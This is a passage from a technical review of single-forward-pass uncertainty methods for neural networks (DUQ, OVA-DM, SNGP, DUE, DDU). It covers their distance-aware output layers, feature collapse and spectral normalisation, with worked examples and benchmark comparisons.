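where y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Gradient descent adjusts the feature extractor and the matrices W_c, but not the centroids. Each centroid is a moving average of its class's transformed features. After every minibatch, the update is

N_c ← γN_c + (1 − γ)n_c

m_c ← γm_c + (1 − γ) Σᵢ W_c h(xᵢ)

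e_c = m_c / N_c

where n_c is the number of images of class c in the minibatch, the sum runs over those images, and γ is usually between 0.99 and 0.999. If every minibatch has ten images of the class and γ is 0.99, the centroid moves 1% of the way to the new images' mean at each step. The centroids still tend to drift apart during training, so DUQ also penalises large network weights.

Yann LeCun and colleagues used networks of this type for images in 1998, but researchers soon dropped them because the centroids were unstable and the gradients vanished. The moving average addresses the instability. The loss addresses the vanishing gradients because, for the correct class, −ln K_c is the squared distance divided by 2nσ², so the pull towards the centroid gets stronger with distance.

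The lengthscale σ is usually short. Van Amersfoort and colleagues chose 0.1 by validation accuracy on both FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, and Hofman and colleagues also use 0.1. Let r be the root-mean-square difference between W_c h(x) and e_c over the n coordinates. With σ = 0.1, K_c falls from 0.61 at r = 0.1 to 0.011 at r = 0.3 and 0.000004 at r = 0.5.

A kernel this steep can saturate because of rounding alone. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) defines the score as 1 minus the largest K_c. In single precision, the score rounds to exactly 1 when r exceeds about 0.59, so all inputs beyond that distance tie. Using the smallest distance as the score gives the same ranking without the ties.

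A more basic weakness is that a single centroid describes each class. Suppose the class "truck" contains pickups at −0.2 in every coordinate and lorries at +0.2. If the two groups are equally common, the centroid is at 0, where there are no trucks. An OOD input at 0 gets the maximum score of 1, while the trucks score 0.14. The loss pushes the extractor to merge the two groups at the centroid, which would raise the trucks' scores but discard differences between images that a detector may need. Van Amersfoort and colleagues suspect that the variety within CIFAR-10 classes encourages this merging, and they add a gradient penalty to keep the K_c sensitive to changes in the input.

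DUQ also cannot separate ambiguity from unfamiliarity. If an image is equally likely to be a 4 or a 9, the expected loss is lowest when K_c is 0.5 for both classes. An OOD input at r = 0.12 from any one centroid has the same score. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* makes the related objection that an ambiguous input lies between two centroids and, because the kernel decays so fast, appears far from both. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge having no formal way to distinguish ambiguous inputs from OOD ones.

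DUQ is hard to scale to many classes. With 512 features and 512-dimensional centroids, each W_c has 262,144 entries, so a thousand classes need 262 million weights, over twenty times as many as a ResNet-18. Training is also fragile. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ did not reach reasonable accuracy with a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. The researchers attributed the failure to the gradient penalty, and got DUQ to work by replacing the penalty and choosing the settings carefully.

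### Distances as logits

A simpler change is to keep the usual output layer's size and replace its inner products with distances. Padhy, Nado and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting One-vs-All Classifiers*, start from logits of the form

z_c = −‖h(x) − w_c‖

where w_c is a centre for class c. The centres are ordinary weights, which gradient descent learns along with the rest of the network.

Passing these logits through softmax discards how far the input is from the classes overall, because softmax depends only on differences between logits. An input at distances 1 and 3 from the centres of two classes gets a probability of 0.88 for the nearer class, and so does an input at distances 101 and 103. Softmax training also doesn't require w_c to be near the class it represents, since an image is correctly classified whenever its class's point is the closest one. In a toy problem with ten classes,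 Padhy and colleagues found that the learned points were poor approximations of the class centres.

Their method, OVA-DM (one-vs-all distinction maximisation), uses a separate yes-or-no probability for each class:

p_c = 2 / (1 + exp(‖h(x) − w_c‖))

The paper prints this formula with a minus sign in the exponent, which would make p_c rise from 1 to 2 with distance. The formula above instead gives 1 at the centre and values between 0 and 1 elsewhere, as the paper's text requires. At distances of 1, 2 and 5, p_c is 0.54, 0.24 and 0.013. In the example with distances of 1 and 101, the larger probability now falls from 0.54 to almost zero.

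OVA-DM uses the same loss as DUQ, with p_c in place of K_c, and its test-time score is the largest p_c. It trains one network for all classes, whereas OVNNI trains a separate network for each class. It has no class-specific matrices, moving averages or gradient penalty, so it changes less of the training procedure than DUQ does, but nothing in it encourages the hidden layers to preserve distances.

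Like DUQ, OVA-DM has trouble with classes that form several clusters. It also separates difficult images poorly from unfamiliar ones. Padhy and colleagues plotted the network's confidence on familiar images it classified correctly, familiar images it got wrong, and OOD images. The confidence scores of the last two groups overlapped heavily. This suits a system that should abstain whenever it may be wrong, and OVA-DM did well on that task. But it was worse than plain softmax at OOD detection. With a CIFAR-10 network tested on the house-number digits of SVHN, OVA-DM had an AUROC of 0.62, compared with 0.70 for softmax.

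The method had trouble matching softmax's accuracy on ImageNet. ImageNet has a thousand classes, so in a minibatch of 4,096 images, each class's yes-or-no question has about four positive examples and over four thousand negative ones. Padhy and colleagues suggest that this gives poor gradients for the centres. The same one-vs-all loss with ordinary logits reached an accuracy similar to softmax's, so the difficulty seems to come from combining the loss with distances.

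### A Gaussian process on random features

A Gaussian process (GP) compares an input with all the training features instead of reducing each class to a point. The Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process (SNGP), which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2020, puts an approximate GP on top of the feature extractor. It also applies spectral normalisation, which limits how much each hidden layer can stretch distances.

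An exact GP is too expensive for a large dataset, so SNGP uses *random Fourier features*, a set of D cosines whose inner products approximate the RBF kernel:

Φ(x) = √(2/D) cos(W h(x) + b)

Liu and colleagues draw the entries of W from a standard Gaussian and those of b uniformly between 0 and 2π, then keep both fixed. Their 2020 experiments use D = 1,024.

To see why this works, take two inputs with features h and h′. For each row w of W, with its phase β₀ in b, the product of the two cosines is

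½ [cos(w·(h − h′)) + cos(w·(h + h′) + 2β₀)]

The first cosine averages to exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2), the RBF kernel with lengthscale 1, and the second averages to zero because its phase is random. The inner product Φ(x)ᵀΦ(x′) therefore approximates the kernel, and the error shrinks as D grows. For two inputs far apart, the kernel is practically zero, but the inner product has a standard deviation of 1/√D, or about 0.03 for 1,024 cosines.

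The rest of the method is Bayesian linear regression on these cosines, adapted to classification:

1. The logit of class k is Φ(x)ᵀβₖ, where βₖ has a standard Gaussian prior. Ordinary gradient descent trains βₖ and the feature extractor together, with a cross-entropy loss and a penalty of ½‖β‖².
2. During the final epoch, the method accumulates a precision matrix, the inverse of the covariance of βₖ. It is I + Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ΦᵢΦᵢᵀ, where pᵢ is the predicted probability of class k for training example i.
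3. Inverting this matrix once gives the covariance Σₖ. At test time, the logit has mean Φᵀβₖ and variance ΦᵀΣₖΦ.

This is a last-layer Laplace approximation like the one Kristiadi and colleagues studied, but with cosines in place of ReLU features. The length of Φ never exceeds √2, so the logits stay bounded along any ray.

The prediction then averages softmax over the distribution of the logits, either by sampling or with the approximation

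p(y | x) = softmax( logit / √(1 + (π/8) var) )

A large variance makes the class probabilities more equal, but the effect is small by itself. With logits of 4, 0 and 0, the top class has a probability of 0.965. Raising the variance to its prior value of 1 lowers this only to 0.937, and lowering it to 0.5 would take a variance of about 82. The mean has a larger effect, because far from the training features an RBF kernel returns the mean logits to about zero, which makes the probabilities nearly equal.

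In the 2022 version, Liu and colleagues also scale the kernel by an amplitude chosen on held-out familiar data. This changes how strongly the variance affects confidence, but they found it generally made little difference to OOD detection, probably because multiplying every variance by the same constant doesn't change their order. For the 2020 OOD tests on CIFAR images, they used a Dempster–Shafer score instead of the variance. This score treats large logits as evidence for the known classes.

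With large datasets, the approximation underestimates uncertainty far from the training data. A model with D cosines has only D directions in which its weights can be uncertain. In regression with unit noise, each training point adds about one unit of precision, shared among those directions. If the points spread this precision evenly, the variance at every input, near or far from the data, is D/(D + N), where N is the number of points. For D = 1,024, that is 0.51 with a thousand points and 0.001 with a million. Real features are spread less evenly, so the variance in empty regions falls more slowly as the dataset grows.

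*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated the problem on a one-dimensional regression task with a gap in the data. SNGP gave wide error bars in the gap when trained on a thousand points, but with a million, the error bars there looked the same as those at the data. An exact GP would keep its uncertainty in the gap no matter how many points surrounded it.

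### The effect of confidence on SNGP's variance

The weight p(1 − p) in the precision matrix makes SNGP's variance depend on the network's confidence as well as on distance. The following is an original calculation that does not come from either paper. Suppose 100 training points have identical features, the vector Φ has length 1, and no other training point overlaps them. For two classes, the precision matrix is I + 100p(1 − p)ΦΦᵀ, and the variance at that location is

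var = 1 / (1 + 100p(1 − p))

If the model predicts p = 0.99, the variance is 1/1.99, or about 0.50. If it predicts p = 0.5, the variance is 1/26, or about 0.04. The number of points and their distance from the test input are the same in both cases. An input far from all data has a variance of 1.

| Predicted p | Variance with 100 points | Variance with 5,000 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.0008 |
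| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 0.999 | 0.91 | 0.17 |

With 100 points and p = 0.999, the model's uncertainty is almost as high at its training data as far from it. More data reduces the variance in every row but doesn't change the order, so the most clear-cut training images still have the highest variance.

The calculation treats p as fixed. If the 100 points were the entire dataset and shared one label, the penalty on β would limit p to about 0.97, and the variance would be 0.24, still six times the variance at p = 0.5. In a real network, other training points can push p higher.

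The formula correctly describes uncertainty about the logit. The loss on a correctly labelled example barely changes between a logit of 4.6, which gives a probability of 0.99, and a logit of 6.9, which gives 0.999, so the training data do little to fix the exact value. This uncertainty has almost no effect on the prediction. For p = 0.99 and a variance of 0.50, the adjusted probability is 0.985. But a detector that uses the variance as a measure of familiarity would rate a familiar but ambiguous input as more familiar than a typical one. Replacing p(1 − p) with a constant weight of 1 would give a variance of about 0.01 at both locations.

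With more than two classes, the 2020 version has a separate precision matrix for each class. An image that is clearly not a truck has a truck probability near 0, so it adds almost nothing to the truck matrix either.

The two papers also differ on how to accumulate the matrix. In 2020, Liu and colleagues gave a moving average for minibatches:

new precision = (1 − m) · old precision + m · Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ΦᵢΦᵢᵀ

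where m is a small constant and the sum covers one minibatch. In 2022 they used the full sum over the final epoch and kept the moving average for endless streams of data. The two rules give different variances. The moving average tends towards the contribution of a typical minibatch instead of the whole dataset, and the identity matrix from the prior gradually fades from it. Anyone who uses the variance as a score should check which rule, and which weight, their implementation applies.

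SNGP's other output, the adjusted softmax, combines ambiguity and unfamiliarity in a single prediction. Sampling the logits could in principle separate them, but *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* points out that this requires the covariance between different classes' logits, which SNGP does not model.

### Inducing points among the features

Van Amersfoort and colleagues proposed deterministic uncertainty estimation (DUE) to keep the GP's uncertainty in regions without training data. DUE replaces the random cosines with a sparse GP, whose inducing points represent the training set. The kernel compares an input's features with the inducing points, which are vectors in the feature space, not images.

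Training starts by computing the features of 1,000 random training images. The k-means algorithm groups these into M clusters, and the cluster centres become the initial inducing points. The average distance between the 1,000 feature vectors becomes the initial lengthscale, so with an RBF kernel, two images whose features are that far apart start with a kernel value of 0.61. Gradient descent then adjusts the inducing points, the GP's other parameters and the feature extractor together to maximise the sparse GP's lower bound on the log probability of the labels. As in SNGP, spectral normalisation constrains the extractor.

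At test time, one pass through the extractor gives the features, and the GP gives a mean and variance for each class's logit. DUE draws 32 samples of the logits, applies softmax to each and averages the results. The OOD score is the entropy of this average. Sampling adds little computation because it does not repeat the pass through the network. On CIFAR-10 with ten inducing points, an epoch of training took 1 minute 47 seconds, compared with 1 minute 43 seconds for an ordinary softmax network.

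The entropy of the averaged prediction is an odd choice for DUE, which was built to preserve the GP's variance, because entropy is also high for familiar but ambiguous inputs. Popescu and colleagues' non-parametric variance would measure only distance from the inducing points, and it could be computed from DUE's existing GP.

DUE also works for regression, where the variance serves directly as the score, whereas DUQ's yes-or-no loss has no regression version. On the Infant Health and Development Program dataset, DUE predicted how much individual children would benefit from a treatment. Referring the 10% most uncertain cases to an expert reduced the error on the rest to 0.48, compared with 0.91 when the referred cases were chosen at random.

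Liu and colleagues dispute the claim that inducing points behave better. In the 2022 version, they repeat the one-dimensional experiment and find that random features follow the exact GP fairly closely, apart from some periodic ripples. They also find that the sparse GP's predictions depend on where the inducing points lie and do not return to the prior away from the data. Liu and colleagues don't claim their method is better in general, and they say newer versions of the sparse GP may fix these problems.

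The two results are compatible. A misplaced inducing point can remove a sparse GP's uncertainty in a gap between training features. Random features can approximate the GP well at moderate sample sizes but still lose that uncertainty as the dataset grows. For a large dataset, inducing points seem safer if they cover the training features and not the gaps between them.

It is less clear how many inducing points to use. With ten points for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, each class might have only one, which gives little more detail than DUQ's centroids. If a class forms two clusters and only one has a nearby inducing point, familiar images in the other will have a high variance. Van Amersfoort and colleagues tried up to 1,000 points and found no significant change in accuracy (95.6% with ten points and 95.5% with 1,000) or in log likelihood. But they measured both on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images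 and did not report how the number of points affects OOD detection. Most of the feature space contains no test images, so a model can change a lot there without affecting either measure.

### Fitting Gaussians after training

The *deep deterministic uncertainty* (DDU) method of Mukhoti and colleagues leaves the softmax classifier in place. The only change to training is spectral normalisation, with minor adjustments to the ResNet architecture. Afterwards, one pass over the training images gives the mean μ_c and covariance S_c of the features in each class. These define a mixture of Gaussians with one component per class:

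q(h) = Σ_c π_c N(h; μ_c, S_c)

where π_c is the share of training images in class c. The OOD score is −ln q(h(x)), which is high if the features are improbable under every component. DDU measures ambiguity separately, by the entropy of the softmax output.

Feature density does not identify ambiguous inputs, because an ambiguous digit can have the same density as a clear one. Since entropy does not show whether an input is familiar, a sensible procedure is to reject inputs with low density first and use entropy to assess ambiguity only in the rest. This avoids the confusion between ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs that affects DUQ, OVA-DM and DUE.

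To check the separation, Mukhoti and colleagues trained networks on increasing fractions of Dirty-MNIST, their mixture of clear and ambiguous digits. The feature density rose with more data while the softmax entropy stayed about the same, as expected if density tracks uncertainty that more data can reduce. However, densities from different networks are not on the same scale, which weakens the evidence from the densities. For example, multiplying all 512 features of a ResNet-18 by 1.1 lowers every log density by 49, although the rescaled features support the same classifications.

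The Gaussian score also avoids saturation, because its logarithm keeps falling with the square of the distance. It can therefore rank inputs that are all very far from the data. Its weaknesses come from how the Gaussian is fitted.

One problem is a shortage of data for estimating the covariances. A Wide ResNet has 640 features, and a 640 × 640 covariance matrix needs at least 641 images to have full rank. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, but CIFAR-100 has only 500. Each CIFAR-100 class therefore has at least 141 directions with no variance, and its density is undefined. The usual remedy is to add a small constant ε to every variance. An input that deviates by δ along an empty direction then has a score higher by about δ²/(2ε), so changing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 multiplies this penalty by ten. DDU still did well on CIFAR-100, which suggests that the problem is manageable in practice,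 but the score there depends partly on a constant that is not derived from the data.

A class's features may also not follow a Gaussian distribution. If they form two tight, equally large clusters at −3 and +3 along one dimension, the fitted Gaussian has mean 0 and variance 9. Its density is highest at 0, in the empty space between the clusters, so an OOD input there gets a higher density than any of the class's training images. Fitting several Gaussians per class would help, but it requires choosing how many. Mukhoti and colleagues used one because it is simple to fit and already gave good results.

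Even when the Gaussians fit well, a density threshold can fail if some classes are more spread out than others. Suppose two equally common classes have Gaussian features in 640 dimensions, and the standard deviation of class A is half that of class B in every dimension. The log density at B's mean is then lower than at A's by 640 ln 2, or about 444. The squared distance from an image to its class mean, in units of that class's variance, is typically about 640 for both classes, and 95% of A's images lie between 570 and 710. But an OOD input near A has a lower density than a typical B image only if its squared distance from A's mean, in the same units, exceeds 1,527. A single threshold that accepts most of class B therefore accepts inputs far outside class A. Scoring each input by its rescaled distance to the nearest mean, instead of by density, removes this effect.

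### The five methods compared

| Method | Distance | Reference | Change to training | Passes per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUQ | Euclidean, after a matrix for each class | One moving-average centroid per class | New output layer and loss, gradient penalty | 1 |
| OVA-DM | Euclidean | One learned centre per class | New output layer and loss | 1 |
| SNGP | RBF kernel, approximated with random cosines | All training features, weighted by p(1 − p) | New output layer, spectral normalisation | 1 |
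| DUE | Kernel on the features | Learned inducing points | New output layer and objective, spectral normalisation | 1, plus 32 samples of the logits |
| DDU | Log density of a Gaussian mixture | Mean and covariance of each class | Spectral normalisation only | 1 |

The single pass is the main practical advantage over ensembles. In their 2020 tests on CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues measured prediction times of 6.25 milliseconds per image for SNGP, 3.91 for an ordinary network and 38.10 for an ensemble of ten. Training time varies more. Van Amersfoort and colleagues measured 103 seconds for an epoch of DUQ, about the same as for training five ordinary networks for an epoch, but only 27 seconds without the gradient penalty.

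DDU is the easiest to add to an existing project, and its success weakens the case for more elaborate output layers. Mukhoti and colleagues tested whether the results of DUQ and SNGP come from those layers or from the constraints on their features. With spectral normalisation, Gaussians fitted after training outperformed both methods on standard image benchmarks. An output layer that shapes the features during training could still be useful where a Gaussian fits badly, for example when there are many classes with few images in each.

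Each of the five methods relies on a single set of features. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, notes that such methods, unlike ensembles, cannot represent several competing explanations of the data. The two approaches can be combined, and in 2022 Liu and colleagues recommended building ensembles of SNGP models where resources allow. The survey also repeats a warning that the reliability of these single-network estimates is sensitive to architecture and training procedure.

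## Feature collapse and the constraints meant to prevent it

*Feature collapse* occurs when a network maps an OOD input to the same features as a training input. No last-layer method can then distinguish the two, because these methods compute their scores from the features alone.

### A network that drops a coordinate

Suppose each input has two coordinates. Class A is centred at (−2, 0) and class B at (2, 0), and the second coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.5 in both classes. The first coordinate separates the classes, so a network with the single feature h(x) = x₁ can classify the training data perfectly. The input (2, 10) is far from all the training data, but its feature value is 2, the same as at the centre of class B.

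Shrinking a coordinate almost to zero can be nearly as bad as removing it. Let h(x) = (x₁, εx₂), where ε is the fraction of the second coordinate that h keeps. The table shows the variance at (2, 10) of a noise-free GP on these features. The GP has an RBF kernel with a lengthscale of 1 and one training input at the centre of each class.

| ε | Feature distance from (2, 10) to the nearest training input | GP variance at (2, 10) |
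|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

A Gaussian fitted to the features, as in DDU, is less affected by shrinkage because it measures distance in standard deviations. For any ε above zero, the input stays 20 standard deviations from the mean of class B, which lowers its log density by 200. But when ε = 0.01, adding a stabilising constant of 0.01 to every variance reduces this drop to 0.5. If ε is zero, no rescaling can recover the coordinate.

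Van Amersfoort and colleagues show the same effect in a network trained on two Gaussian clusters. When they passed a grid of unrelated points through it, the network compressed the whole plane nearly to a line and mapped a point from an empty region on top of one of the classes.

### Why training removes information

Cross-entropy penalizes a network when irrelevant variation affects its predictions. Suppose the logit for the correct class is 4 and the other logit is 0, so the loss is 0.018. If the irrelevant second coordinate randomly adds 2 to the correct logit or subtracts 2 from it, the loss is 0.002 half the time and 0.127 the other half. The average is 0.065, more than three times the original loss, because the loss is a convex function of the logit.

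The network could still keep x₂ among its features and give it no weight in the output. However, keeping x₂ doesn't lower the loss, and the usual penalty on large weights discourages any weights that carry it forward. The network learns from the training data alone to ignore x₂, so it ignores x₂ in every input, including the OOD one.

*Deep kernel learning* may add a more direct incentive. It replaces the kernel k(x, x′) with k(h(x), h(x′)) and trains the network's weights as if they were parameters of the kernel. DUE, the inducing-point method, is one example. For regression with N training points, the objective is the log marginal likelihood, which measures how probable the labels are under the GP before it has been fitted to them:

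ln p(y) = −½ yᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹y − ½ ln|K + s²I| + constant

The first term measures how well the kernel fits the labels. The second, the complexity penalty, favours a kernel matrix K with a small determinant. This determinant approaches zero as the features of any two training inputs approach each other, because the corresponding rows of K become equal.

Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, argue that the complexity penalty dominates. Kernels usually have an adjustable amplitude, and when it is set optimally, the first term equals −N/2 whatever the features are. They conclude that the main way left to improve the objective is to correlate the training inputs as much as possible. Van Amersfoort and colleagues use this result to explain feature collapse, arguing that the objective can grow without limit if the network can move features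 arbitrarily close together and the learned noise goes to zero, although a real network's limited capacity prevents this.

Wilson, Hu and colleagues, who introduced deep kernel learning, dispute the argument in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (2025). They point out that the best amplitude depends on the labels and on the rest of the kernel, so substituting it into the objective brings back a term that measures fit. They also note that the original argument would apply to an ordinary RBF kernel, where a very long lengthscale makes the determinant small. If the argument held, GPs would always learn long lengthscales and fit almost straight lines, which doesn't happen in practice.

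A calculation with two training inputs, constructed for this report, helps to settle the dispute. Let ρ be the correlation between the two inputs under the kernel, and let their labels be either equal (1 and 1) or different (1 and −1). Without noise, and with the amplitude at its best value, the objective apart from its constant is

equal labels: −1 + ½ ln[(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)]

different labels: −1 − ½ ln[(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)]

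| ρ | Equal labels | Different labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | −2.47 |
| 0.99 | 1.65 | −3.65 |
| 0.999 | 2.80 | −4.80 |

The determinant of the amplitude-free kernel matrix is the same in both columns, so Wilson and colleagues are right that it does not determine the outcome by itself. Merging inputs with different labels worsens the objective, but merging inputs with equal labels, which differ only in ways irrelevant to the label, improves it. This improvement is unlimited if there is no noise, but if the noise variance is a tenth of the amplitude, the equal-label column can't rise above 0.52. The rebuttal therefore weakens the general claim about over-correlation but not the explanation of feature collapse.

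Ober and colleagues also report that training on the marginal likelihood can overfit worse than ordinary network training, and that a fully Bayesian treatment of the weights can avoid this. Wilson and colleagues agree that such a treatment could help, though it requires a lot of computation, and suggest pretraining the network and then freezing it as another option. Freezing removes the incentive to collapse features that deep kernel training creates, but it preserves any collapse that happened during pretraining.

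### The bi-Lipschitz condition

The proposed remedy is to make the feature extractor a *bi-Lipschitz map*, which neither stretches nor shrinks the distance between any two inputs by more than fixed factors:

L₁‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂‖x − x′‖, with L₁ > 0

The lower bound rules out feature collapse by requiring different inputs to have different features. The network that drops x₂ violates this bound, since (2, 0) and (2, 10) are ten units apart but have the same feature. The upper bound keeps the features smooth, so a small change in the input can't change them much.

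DUQ, the centroid method, encourages this with a *gradient penalty*. For each training input it adds to the loss

λ(‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c‖² − 1)²

where K_c is the kernel value for class c, ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the input and λ is the weight of the penalty. The penalty is two-sided, so it discourages both a score that barely responds to the input and one that responds too strongly. Van Amersfoort and colleagues later described it as easy to implement but only a soft constraint, whose stability and effectiveness depend on λ.

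Another weakness of the gradient penalty is that it constrains only the sum of the K_c, a single number whose gradient at any input points in one direction. A sum that changes with x₁ at the target rate and ignores x₂ incurs no penalty. The penalty therefore prevents the sum from being flat in every direction at once, which is a much weaker constraint than a lower bound on the distance between features.

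Liu and colleagues raise a different objection. In a residual network, each block adds a correction g(x) to its input x, and forcing the gradient of x + g(x) to have length 1 can push g towards zero, so that the block does nothing. This concern is reasonable for constraints on individual blocks, but it applies less directly to DUQ, which penalises the gradient of the final score.

Reversible networks can guarantee the condition because their layers lose no information. But they do no downscaling, need much more memory and can be difficult to train. SNGP and DUE instead use residual networks with *spectral normalisation*. The spectral norm of a weight matrix W is its largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. At every training step, the method estimates this norm by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by W and its transpose. If the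 estimate exceeds a chosen limit c, the method scales W down so that the estimate equals c.

Spectral normalisation sets an upper bound on how much a layer can stretch the distance between two inputs, but no lower bound. A weight matrix of zeros, for example, satisfies any upper bound and maps every input to the same point. The lower bound comes from the skip connection, which carries the residual block's input forward unchanged.

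### What the bounds guarantee

Write a residual block as h(x) = x + g(x), and suppose that g never stretches a distance by more than a factor a. For a simple block with g(x) = ReLU(Wx + b), limiting the spectral norm of W to a is enough, because ReLU doesn't increase distances. The difference between two outputs is

h(x) − h(x′) = (x − x′) + (g(x) − g(x′))

The second bracket has length at most a‖x − x′‖. It can therefore cancel at most that much of the first bracket, or add at most that much to it:

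(1 − a)‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + a)‖x − x′‖

Each further block multiplies the bounds by the same factors, so L blocks give L₁ = (1 − a)ᴸ and L₂ = (1 + a)ᴸ. Liu and colleagues state the result for 0 < a ≤ 1, but at a = 1 the lower bound is zero, so collapse is possible.

| a | Lower bound, ten blocks | Upper bound, ten blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 58 |
| 0.9 | 0.0000000001 | 613 |
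| 1 | 0 | 1,024 |

With a = 0.5, two pairs of inputs that are equally far apart can have feature distances that differ by a factor of 3¹⁰, or 59,049. The OOD input (2, 10) could have features only 0.01 away from those of a training input. A noise-free GP with a lengthscale of 1 would then give the OOD input a variance of about 0.0001, so the guarantee is far too weak to ensure detection.

Bounds like these are often pessimistic because they assume the worst case at every layer. Here, that means every block subtracts half of the same coordinate. If that coordinate is irrelevant to the label, the training loss also encourages this. A limit of a = 0.1 would give a useful guarantee, but it would restrict what the network can learn because each block could make only small changes to its input.

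### The norm limits in published models

The theorem requires a < 1, and the main image models do not meet this requirement.

| Model | Norm limit | Constrained layers | Positive lower bound from the theorem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNGP, Wide ResNet on CIFAR | 6 | Convolutions | No |
| SNGP, BERT on user requests | 0.95 | One dense layer near the output | No, most layers are unconstrained |
| DUE, Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 | 3 | Convolutions and batch normalisation | No |
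| DUE, small network on toy data | 0.95 | Four residual layers | Yes, about 0.000006 for these layers |

With a = 6, the theorem's lower factor is 1 − 6 = −5. Distances are never negative, so this lower bound rules nothing out. Liu and colleagues recommend the smallest limit that preserves the original network's predictive performance, and van Amersfoort and colleagues chose theirs in a similar way. Both limits were too high for the theorem to give a useful bound.

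The actual stretching can exceed these limits. For most convolutions, DUE's power iteration gives only a lower estimate of the true norm. Batch normalisation also rescales each channel by its own factor. In ordinary Wide ResNets, van Amersfoort and colleagues found factors of up to about 12, with 95% of them above 1. DUE constrains these factors but SNGP doesn't, so in SNGP a convolution with a norm of 6 followed by a factor of 12 could stretch distances 72-fold.

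Reducing the dimension rules out a lower bound on feature distances that holds for all possible images. A CIFAR image has 3,072 values and a Wide ResNet's last hidden layer has 640, and no continuous map can send every point of a 3,072-dimensional region to a different point in 640 dimensions. The bound could still hold on the much lower-dimensional surface where natural images lie. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge that downsampling is not bi-Lipschitz and that DUE's uncertainty is therefore not guaranteed to be correct.

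Liu and colleagues added no regularisation to the transformer layers of BERT, a pretrained language model. They judged that these layers already preserved distances because of pretraining, and that more regularisation might do harm. This is a plausible empirical judgement, but it doesn't follow from the theorem.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge the gap for images. They note that a < 1 is sufficient but not necessary, and ask whether another mechanism is at work under the looser limits. Spectral normalisation with a high limit may still be a useful regulariser, but the evidence for it then has to come from experiments.

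### Separating the constraint from the output layer

SNGP changes both the hidden layers and the output layer, so in 2022 Liu and colleagues also tested each change alone on *two moons*, a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents. The ordinary network mapped familiar and OOD points close together. Spectral normalisation alone improved the features, but confidence remained high far from the data with the usual output layer. With only the GP layer, the features were still degenerate and confidence stayed high near the OOD points. With both changes, confidence was low away from the training data.

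The next table shows the 2020 results on larger tasks. The image columns give AUPR, and the last column gives AUROC on the CLINC dataset for separating requests a virtual assistant can handle from those it can't.

| Model | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 against SVHN | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | CLINC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.781 | 0.835 | 0.882 | 0.745 | 0.897 |
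| Spectral normalisation only | 0.974 | 0.859 | 0.879 | 0.745 | 0.922 |
| GP layer only | 0.976 | 0.887 | 0.876 | 0.746 | 0.941 |
| Both (SNGP) | 0.990 | 0.905 | 0.923 | 0.801 | 0.969 |

The CIFAR-100 columns are the best evidence for the theory. Neither spectral normalisation nor the GP layer helped by itself, but together they raised AUPR by 0.041 and 0.056, as expected if detection needs both informative features and an output layer that measures distance. Adding spectral normalisation to the GP layer improved the score in every column, although the gain on CIFAR-10 against SVHN was only 0.014, with reported variation of about 0.01.

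That column is also hard to reconcile with the theory, because spectral normalisation alone raised AUPR from 0.781 to 0.974 even though the output layer still measured distance from decision boundaries. The ordinary network's result looks unusually poor, since Monte Carlo dropout with the same architecture reached 0.971.

The choice of score may explain part of this. For K classes with logits fₖ, Liu and colleagues used the Dempster–Shafer score, K/(K + Σₖ exp fₖ), for every model. Adding 5 to every logit greatly lowers this uncertainty score but leaves the softmax probabilities and the training loss unchanged. Cross-entropy doesn't fix the overall level of an ordinary network's logits, so comparing that level between inputs may be a poor test of the network. Liu and colleagues chose the score because it worked better for distance-aware models.

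DUE's own comparison has a different weakness, which is that it can't separate the effect of spectral normalisation from that of the architecture. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained two deep-kernel classifiers, SV-DKL and GPDNN, on CIFAR-10 and tested how well they detected SVHN images as out-of-distribution. Without the constraint, SV-DKL had an accuracy of 93.6%, but its AUROC was 0.498, no better than chance. With the constraint, its AUROC was 0.959, and GPDNN's rose from 0.876 to 0.958. However, the unconstrained models used VGG-19, which has no skip connections, and the constrained ones used a Wide ResNet. An ordinary Wide ResNet with a softmax layer had an AUROC of 0.932, which suggests that the architecture matters a lot.

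These benchmark results support combining spectral normalisation with a GP layer, but they don't show why the combination works, because none of them measures whether feature distances track input distances. The technique remains in use, and *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2026) still gives feature collapse as the reason for putting spectral-normalised residual networks inside deep kernels.

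### Which distance should the features preserve?

Even a network that satisfied the condition exactly might preserve the wrong distance. Spectral norms are based on Euclidean distance, so for an image classifier the bounds apply to differences between pixel values. RBF kernels on raw MNIST pixels failed to separate some OOD images from test digits, and a network that preserved pixel distances would have the same problem.

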